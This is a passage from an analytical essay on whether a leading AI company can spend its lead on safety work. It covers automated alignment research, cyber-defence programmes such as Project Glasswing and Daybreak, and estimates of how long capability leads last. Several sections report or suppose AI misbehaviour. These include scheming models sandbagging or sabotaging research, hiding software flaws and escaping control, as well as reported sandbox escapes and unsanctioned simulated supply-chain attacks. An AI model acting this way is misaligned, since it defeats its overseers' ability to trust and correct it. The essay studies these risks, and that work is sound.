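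Distrust also makes evaluation harder. When people assess a colleague's work, they rely partly on what they know about how the colleague produced it, and they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Developers have much less evidence of this kind about an untrusted model, so they must rely more on checking the finished work. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting empirical research than conceptual research from a possible schemer.

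A scheming model could withhold its best work (sandbagging) or sabotage the research. Sabotage is more dangerous than ordinary error because the model designs its faults to survive review. For example, a model working on lie detection might produce a detector that works on every model except its own successors. Sandbagging leaves no faults to find, so to detect it a developer needs an independent estimate of how good the work should have been.

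Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could help with both problems. Researchers could give agents questions that people have already answered, but too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data, and compare the agents' answers with the human ones. They could also tell one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and see how many of them a team of reviewers catches with AI help. A company could run these exercises before its lead starts to matter. Chen's and Kirgis's experiments don't replace them, because neither team told its agents to sabotage anything.

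Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models. He says that trying to get safe research from actual schemers "should scare us" and that a company on track to do this should first look for another plan. If it goes ahead, it needs strong checks on the work, measures against sandbagging, and restrictions that block the models' other dangerous options. It should mainly aim for research that lets it stop depending on possible schemers.

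He still thinks automation is worth attempting. Companies already have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. A drug company, for example, also needs to know whether an AI's research is sound. More importantly, empirical research can improve the methods for checking conceptual research. Automated researchers could test ways of supervising AI work, study how models behave in situations their training didn't cover, and look inside them for signs of scheming.

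His case relies on people needing only modest conceptual advances before they can build a trustworthy automated researcher. He is "cautiously optimistic" about this, and expects them to mainly need a lot of empirical work of the kind researchers already do. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt it, since even deciding to trust that researcher requires someone to weigh a large body of overlapping evidence correctly. Empirical work can inform this judgement but can't replace it.

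### How much faster the research goes

The plan Chan remembered from 2024 needed models that made researchers two or three times as productive. The best-known figures on AI research inside companies come from the companies themselves and cover AI research in general, most of which is not about safety.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) reports that agents logged roughly 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of a person's work.

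This measures activity rather than results, so it may not be the threefold gain the plan hoped for, even though it looks like one. OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but available computing power had grown substantially, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

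The agents still needed frequent help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI expected to take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) instead describes the four to eight hours as the agents' working time. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents rarely did high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

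Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, also published in September 2026, rates AI's involvement in the company's AI research and development, from none to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

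*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures the share of work that AI leads, which can be high even if research isn't much faster. An agent can lead a task that then waits a week for review, or one that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The index is also weak evidence about safety research, which in a sample week in July received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion used by AI-driven work.

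The same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Some researchers could still have become twice as productive, because a whole company's progress also depends on computing power, review and decisions about what to try. But even AI research as a whole had not clearly achieved the hoped-for gain. Alignment research could have gained more than that on well-measured problems like Chen's, and has probably gained less where it depends on conceptual judgement.

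Readers of Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) disagreed about how much limited AIs could do. One thought that AIs that could complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas of their own, might make safety work five to ten times faster if they were cheap and fast enough. Another replied that this speedup would require such tasks to make up more than 90 percent of the work, because people lose time explaining what they want and correcting mistakes. The second reader thought that real progress on alignment depends on a human gaining a deep understanding of intelligence, which those tasks mostly don't provide. How much these AIs can contribute therefore depends as much on how people divide up the problem as on how good the models are.

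### Objections to the approach

Clymer's post answers an objection that he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The objection is that developers want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements will learn to repeat their mistakes more persuasively. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. One reader added that the worrying output is subtly wrong, with errors that can take longer to find than doing the work from scratch.

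Clymer suggests training AIs in good habits of inquiry, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. For example, a grader might assess how an AI handles evidence about student loans and university enrolment, but avoid the question of gun control. Developers could then ask several such AIs to research and debate a hard question. The graders would need to recognise good ways of looking for answers, but wouldn't need to know the answers themselves. Clymer admits that this fails if the AIs are seriously misaligned, because they could learn only to look truthful. Controlled models are those in which a developer can't rule out serious misalignment. His proposal therefore applies better to models that developers already have some reason to trust, and controlled models would first have to help produce the evidence for that trust.

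Wentworth made a broader case against control in January 2025. He argued that controlling early AIs does not address the main danger, which comes from the superintelligence that people build later. In his view, early AIs could cause a catastrophe without escaping or scheming if they gave their developers flawed alignment research that looked sound and the developers relied on it.

The usual defence of control is that it only has to make early AIs usable, and that people can then use those AIs to develop better checks for later research. Most of Wentworth's point still holds, because a company could contain its models perfectly, accept a flawed result from them and build something disastrous. Time spent on containment is therefore a poor measure of whether the strategy is working, and a company short of skilled people may need more of them to check research than to prevent escapes.

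The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that AI labour will stay either unsafe or unhelpful until humans make radical progress themselves. It argues that any AI strong enough to help with the hard part of alignment research would already be dangerous. Carlsmith discusses a similar view, that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be scheming. He points out that this view makes strong predictions about how much science AIs can do without scheming, so it should lose support if apparently non-scheming AIs keep doing more science.

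He agrees that building superintelligence safely requires deep understanding, but he doubts that it must come from research nobody can test. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could check its predictions. People also learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through experiment and mathematics. The comparison has a weakness that Bowkis and colleagues would recognise, since engineers could lose some rockets and keep going.

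Chen's results are evidence against the claim that AI labour is unhelpful, at least for known failures. The institute's supporters could reasonably answer that those failures were never the hard part. A better test would use alignment ideas that were hard to find but are now broadly accepted by researchers. Clymer proposes a similar test, in which developers keep alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of a model's training data and see how much of it the model can rediscover.

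## Defensive work that outlasts the lead

A leading company could also use its controlled models for defence. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used web server and the maintainers repair it, everyone who installs the repair becomes harder to hack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI that has escaped from a careless rival. By contrast, an alignment method makes a rival's model safer only if the rival adopts it.

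Defence therefore helps with the last of the six premises, that the results must also protect against outside systems. It also keeps some of its value if the lead ends early. A power company that has repaired half the dangerous flaws in its software is safer, though its risk may not have fallen by half, since an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

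Carlsmith lists several defences against rogue AI that AI labour could strengthen, starting with software security. AIs can read code, test whether a suspected flaw is real and draft a repair, but the code's owners still have to accept the repair and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Carlsmith also mentions formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If AIs could prove enough of the world's code secure, hacking might become much harder everywhere, but people would have to agree on the specifications and replace the old programs.

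AIs could also watch for rogue AIs, for instance by searching server logs and payment records for activity that no person or company will account for. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview has already done similar work on fraud, helping a bank stop a false $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But the necessary records belong to banks, cloud companies and telephone networks, which would have to share them voluntarily or under a law. Someone would also need the authority to shut down any rogue AI the monitor finds. Monitoring is less durable than a software repair, because a monitor built today may miss a stronger AI next year.

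Biological defence depends more than other defensive work on physical steps such as trials and manufacturing. Carlsmith's examples include rapid tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccine development and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may be able to disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Governments can stockpile some protective equipment, such as masks, without waiting for a stronger model. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick during the Covid pandemic. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Trials, manufacturing and review took most of the time in between. A company with a six-month lead could therefore design a new countermeasure but lose the lead before the countermeasure protects anyone.

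### Agreements that each side can check

Defensive work could also lengthen the time available by making an agreement to slow down enforceable. Two countries might both prefer to pause AI development but keep going because each expects the other to cheat. To reassure them, an inspector must verify that neither is secretly training a stronger model, without exposing commercial or military secrets.

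Carlsmith thinks AIs could help design monitoring devices built into chips, along with inspections that both sides can trust and that protect their privacy. AIs might also negotiate and find deals that people had missed. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap adds searches for covert projects and better methods for checking what a data centre has computed. In one of its schemes, an AI monitors a site's activity and discloses only whether the site complied. The two sides could then delete that copy of the AI so that it doesn't retain the site's secrets, as a human inspector would.

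This requires an inspector that both sides trust, but even a controlled model's own developer can't vouch for it. A scheming inspector might approve a forbidden training run, particularly if the run would produce a more powerful ally. Developers can at least test an inspector's competence with a contest in which one team hides a training run and another team's inspector looks for it. Greenblatt and Larsen think that much verification research suits such contests, so it may be easier to check than conceptual alignment research.

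Factories would have to build the new devices into their chips, and chips already in use would lack them. Governments would have to admit inspectors, pass laws requiring companies to cooperate, and decide how to respond to a breach. A company could use its lead to build a working prototype and then find that no government is ready to use it.

### Restricted release in 2026

The largest trial so far has been in cyber defence. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, after finding that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

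In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In August it began offering business customers code scans by the successor model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that these customers receive the findings without direct access to the model.

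OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) lists Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Oracle among the companies already building OpenAI's models into their security work. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI verifies defenders' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors their use of the models.

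GPT-6 Astra went to a smaller group. OpenAI announced on 1 September that selected testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether the most exposed ones got help first.

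Neither programme fully carries out the strategy of using up a lead on safety work. Restricting who may use a model doesn't stop its developer from building a stronger one, and Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 by August.

### From discovery to repair

Anthropic's work on open-source software gives the clearest public record of how many flaws get repaired. Claude models produce a list of candidate flaws. An outside security firm reproduces some of these, assesses how serious they are and writes reports. Anthropic sends others straight to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release repairs. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 candidates, and maintainers had received 5,087 reports and repaired 629 of the flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

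Anthropic calls human checking the rate-limiting step, but its own figures suggest that repair limits progress about as much. Roughly 13 percent of the candidates had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had repaired roughly 12 percent of those.

The backlog is growing too. On 22 May the same dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 repairs (recorded at the time in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Between then and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three flaws a day. At that rate of repair, they would need almost four years to clear the outstanding reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate probably overstates the work left, because some reports are mistaken or repeat known flaws, and Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers release without an announcement.

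Critics think the results are worse than this. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger on Anthropic's site, just 15 of them newly marked since early September. It also counted more than 1,600 duplicates. On either count, maintainers had repaired fewer than one reported flaw in eight. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to judge its claims. Anthropic withholds them to protect users until repairs are widely installed, which is a good reason, but outsiders have to rely on its word.

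Repairs go much faster when the owner of the code has staff to make them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and Anthropic says some asked it to slow down. When they did repair a serious flaw, they took two weeks on average.

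Sending unchecked findings to maintainers shifts the work of checking to them without reducing it. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

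OpenAI has put more emphasis on repair. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," it said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Its Patch the Planet initiative pays security researchers to work with maintainers, and more than 30 projects had joined by June. By then its Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases and marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 629, because it covers findings of unknown severity that the tool marked as fixed automatically.

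OpenAI later used GPT-6 Cyber, a security model it introduced in November, to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of what happened to the 948 issues the model found. CyberScoop reported that the issues' owners had patched them. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI had prepared patches and that the whole search cost $1.2 million. If TechCrunch is right, OpenAI paid about $1,300 per issue to find it and draft a patch, which maintainers still had to review and release.

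### How the head start ran out

Anthropic's public head start over OpenAI lasted about three weeks, judging by a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

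The scores moved apart again in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Still, the results make it hard to argue that Anthropic was the only company with this ability for long. Schneier denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws.

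| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported | Repaired | Installed | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Thousands | No count | No count | No count | None known to have finished AISI's test |
| 30 April | No count | No count | No count | No count | GPT-5.5 finishes in 2 of 10 attempts |
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | No count | GPT-5.5 finishes in 3 of 10 in AISI's May results |
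| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | No count | GPT-6 Astra announced, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |

Finding flaws took very little of this head start, but checking and repairing them took all of it and months more. Three weeks after GPT-5.5's result, maintainers had repaired only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

Installing repairs takes even longer. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it, or for about 45 days after a repair appears, so that users have time to update. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers had repaired it in two weeks, users would have had until early June to install the repair, about five weeks after GPT-5.5's result. Many would have taken longer, and nobody publishes a count of installations. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, each of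 which must be updated before the repair protects it.

The comparison may understate Anthropic's lead for two reasons. Anthropic began scanning before the announcement, which gave it a longer head start. OpenAI also had safeguards on GPT-5.5, so it wasn't clearly the kind of unprotected rival model that sets the deadline for repairs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and open-weight models tend to arrive later than the best closed ones. But at about three repairs a day, even another year would be enough to fix only about 1,200 flaws.

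A company that wants to protect open-source software during its lead should therefore fund checking, repair and installation. A stronger model that only finds more flaws will lengthen the queue. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to pay for some of this work. Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The Next Web describes Anthropic's fund as credits too. Credits pay for AI labour, which was already plentiful, so they will help most where maintainers can use AI to check reports and test repairs.

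### Tools that also help attackers

A model that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also find them for attackers. A written record of an unrepaired flaw is dangerous too, and by November Anthropic's reports covered more than 4,400 flaws with no known repair. Even a repair can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News, says AI can turn such a comparison into a working attack in 30 minutes. If he is right, releasing a repair puts people who are slow to install it at greater risk until they do.

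So far there is little sign of a wave of attacks using these flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This is mildly reassuring, but the count covers only published flaws and detected attacks.

Restricting the models limits misuse but makes defenders' work somewhat harder. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. The general model complied with 1.5 percent of them, or 2 percent when used through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red, complied with 95 percent. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who strip the guardrails from open-weight models. Their complaint is reasonable because testing a defence often means attacking it. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by sharing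 a model's findings without sharing the model, as Anthropic does with its code scans.

### Untrusted models inside security systems

Security work gives an untrusted model the access that a scheming model would want. The model reads the code that protects other systems, and it may write changes that millions of computers install. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the targets install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Over the summer, OpenAI's models also broke out of their test environments and into a real code repository.

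Both companies say their newer models behave better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to leave its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. These improvements matter for ordinary overreach but are weaker evidence about whether the models scheme.

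The risk depends a good deal on the task. When a model claims to have found a flaw, it can supply a demonstration for people to test in isolation. A repair needs more care, since it might fix one flaw and introduce another. A model's assurance that a program has no serious flaws left is very weak evidence, because a scheming model could hide the most useful ones to exploit later.

A developer can reduce that last risk by having another company's model search the same code. The duplicates that VulnCheck counts against Anthropic show that separate searches find many of the same flaws. Repairs are harder to protect this way because someone has to read them before release, and the people able to do that are the maintainers who already have thousands of reports waiting.

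## How long leads last and what shortens them

OpenAI matched Anthropic's hacking model within about three weeks with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker could not download it and remove its safeguards. A company can lose its lead over one rival while staying ahead of a more dangerous one, so when planning a pause it has to know which rival's catch-up time it is estimating.

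### Which arrival ends the window

A company may pause development at a model that it can control but that could cause a catastrophe if unrestrained. If the next laboratory to reach that level restricts and monitors its models just as well, its arrival doesn't end the time available for safety work. But if the rival keeps developing more capable models, it may build one that its restrictions can't control, and the paused company has no way to prevent this.

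The leader's time for safety work ends as soon as a rival with poor controls starts using a comparable model internally, even if the rival never releases it. The rival might run thousands of copies on its own research, with broad access to its computers. A scheming model could escape or tamper with its successor before the public had heard of either. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful rival from a careless one, and the companies whose agents broke out in 2026 had also thought their tests were contained. Unless the leader has good evidence that a rival's controls are sound, it should plan as if its time will run out when that rival first has a comparable model running internally.

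The release of an open-weight model with matching capabilities ends a lead permanently. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an October 2026 example in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

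A lead ends without warning if someone steals a copy of the leader's model. A rival developing its own model needs time to reach the leader's level, but a thief needs only enough computers to run the stolen copy, whether the leader was two months ahead or two years.

The window ends when the first of these uncontrolled systems appears. Published measurements are most informative about open-weight models. They provide little information about rivals' internal models and none about when a theft might happen.

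### What the published gaps measure

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The top model on the index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models does. If it releases the best model in January and an even better one in March, the first model loses the top place even though no rival has caught up.

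The ranking can also make a lead look longer than it is, because it leaves out models that companies use only internally. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), says that Anthropic's staff had access to a Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. That model may have differed slightly from the version Anthropic announced. Still, a competitor that topped the public ranking in March could have been behind without knowing it.

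Epoch measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model available on each date and finding the last time the best closed model was not significantly better. From January to late May 2026, the lag averaged four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure open-weight models had not been catching up.

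The true gap is probably larger than public benchmarks suggest, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Their developers may be tuning them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's figure from four months to nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host the open models for these tests may run them badly.

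In July 2026 the UK government's AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Epoch's cyber index put the gap at six to seven months in October, but the two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. It chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. Depending on the test, this one model was between two and eight months behind:

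| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The lag also depends on the skill. Two months after DeepSeek's model, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged similar to a six-month-old American model overall and to a four-month-old one on hacking. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3. scaling01 judged it comparable to the best American models at coding, but it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues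 (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. For safety, the relevant lag is in the abilities that could do damage, and an average across many skills may hide it.

Even for a single ability, how long a lead lasts depends on how reliable the rival has to be. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the best American models. On the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If one success is enough to worry about, the lag was a little over three months from Mythos Preview's announcement, but it had not yet ended if the attack has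 to work most of the time.

Estimates for China as a whole are similar. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. These figures compare publicly known models, and a careless Chinese laboratory's internal model could arrive earlier.

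China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This is compatible with a lag of half a year, because the gap measures a difference in scores, not time. Ratings on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, don't measure time either. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the leading American model had 1,503 points in March and the leading Chinese one had 1,464, a difference of about 2.7 percent. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

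### Turning a gap into months

Most published lags count the months since the leader was at the rival's present level, but a company about to pause needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. By the first measure, scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier, but it expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced that model. The forecast extends a fitted trend and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which had no official score on Epoch's index.

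The simplest way to convert a gap in scores into time is to divide it by the rate of progress. In September 2026, the top two models on Epoch's index scored 167 and 165, and the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a rival with the second model would have been about 1.7 months behind.

This gap is too small for the index to measure reliably. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5, for example, runs from about 155 to 166. Some of the uncertainty affects all models alike, so the difference between two models is more certain than either score. But Epoch measured the open-weight lag in two ways, one allowing for error and one not, and the results differed by two months. That is more than the gap between September's top two, so a company in first place could not have concluded from the index that it had any time to spend on safety work.

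If the leader pauses completely, the time until a rival reaches its level is

**T = G / r**

where G is the capability gap when the pause begins and r is the rival's rate of progress. Suppose the leader is seven points ahead and took six months to cover those points, a rate of 14 points a year. A rival that moves at the same rate needs six months too. If the rival moves 1.5 times as fast, at 21 points a year, it needs only four.

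Rivals can move faster than the leader did, because they know which approaches worked and can copy some of them, but they don't always. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. At Z.ai's rate, a seven-point gap would last about five months. Leaving out Mythos Preview lowers Anthropic's figure to 18.1, so a single model can change these rates considerably.

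A company might slow down without stopping. If the leader in the example halved its speed to seven points a year, a rival moving at 14 would need a year to catch up, but it would still reach the leader's *original* level in six months. If a model of that strength is already dangerous without good controls, staying ahead for another six months doesn't postpone the deadline for having those controls ready.

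The rival's rate may also depend on what the leader does. Greenblatt and Larsen describe an extreme case in which China advances mainly through leaked American work, so an American pause would lower r as well. A pause would barely slow a rival with its own researchers and plenty of computing power.

### The same lead when research speeds up

A six-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, so the leader's model can handle tasks nearly three times as long as the rival's model can. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would be three doublings, and the leader's model could handle tasks eight times as long.

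G therefore grows even though the lead in months stays the same. Whether this allows a longer pause depends on r. If the leader's research doubles in speed, its six-month lead covers 14 index points instead of seven. A rival still advancing at 14 points a year would need twelve months to catch up. But if the rival's own models start to speed up its research as they reach the same levels, it could close the gap in six months, as before, or sooner if it can copy the leader's work.

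Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with more computing power would benefit more from using AIs for research, because they can run more copies of the best ones. In April it described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. If the gains become much larger, the leader could pull further ahead without any new advantage in hardware.

Faster research also makes a leak more damaging. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a theft that brought a rival one month closer would give it as much progress as ten months of research does now.

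### What shortens a lead

Theft could shorten a lead the most, but its effect is the hardest to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. That forecast is about spying in general and includes no estimate of how often a company should expect its models to be stolen.

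A rival can use stolen weights at once, but with stolen methods it still has to train its own model. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that this takes about three months even if the rival knows exactly what to do. The developer's own AI might also help a rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that a superintelligent AI could send its code to foreign governments, with instructions, and promise them world domination. Restrictions that stop an untrusted model from copying itself out of the company therefore also protect the lead.

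A rival can take a slower route, often called distillation, in which it sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can transfer much of the stronger model's ability if the rival's model is large enough. Researchers who distilled DeepSeek-R1 got a model with 32 billion parameters to score 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 28.9 percent.

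Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a rival needs several-fold, but by less than the tenfold gap between many Chinese companies and the frontier. The rival must still do some trial-and-error training of its own.

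The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the most direct estimate of the lead in months. According to Heffernan, it estimates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The result fits the observed gap of six and a half months, but other kinds of copying could explain some of the catch-up. Heffernan also reports accusations that Moonshot used distillation and trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

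A leader that used its best model only inside the company would give rivals no outputs to train on, which suits a strategy of restricted internal work. But every customer with access to the model, including a defender in a programme like Glasswing, gives rivals another possible way to copy it.

Publication reveals methods, and sometimes just that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some with several times less training compute. These cases suggest that a lead based on one good idea is easily lost. The strategy also depends on the leader sharing its safety methods, but some of those may make models more capable, so publishing them would help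 rivals catch up.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Epoch AI doubts that this helps the followers much, because people also move to the richest companies. It estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. However, 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's top AI researchers are staying in China. None of this evidence shows how many months staff moves take off a lead.

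### What lengthens it

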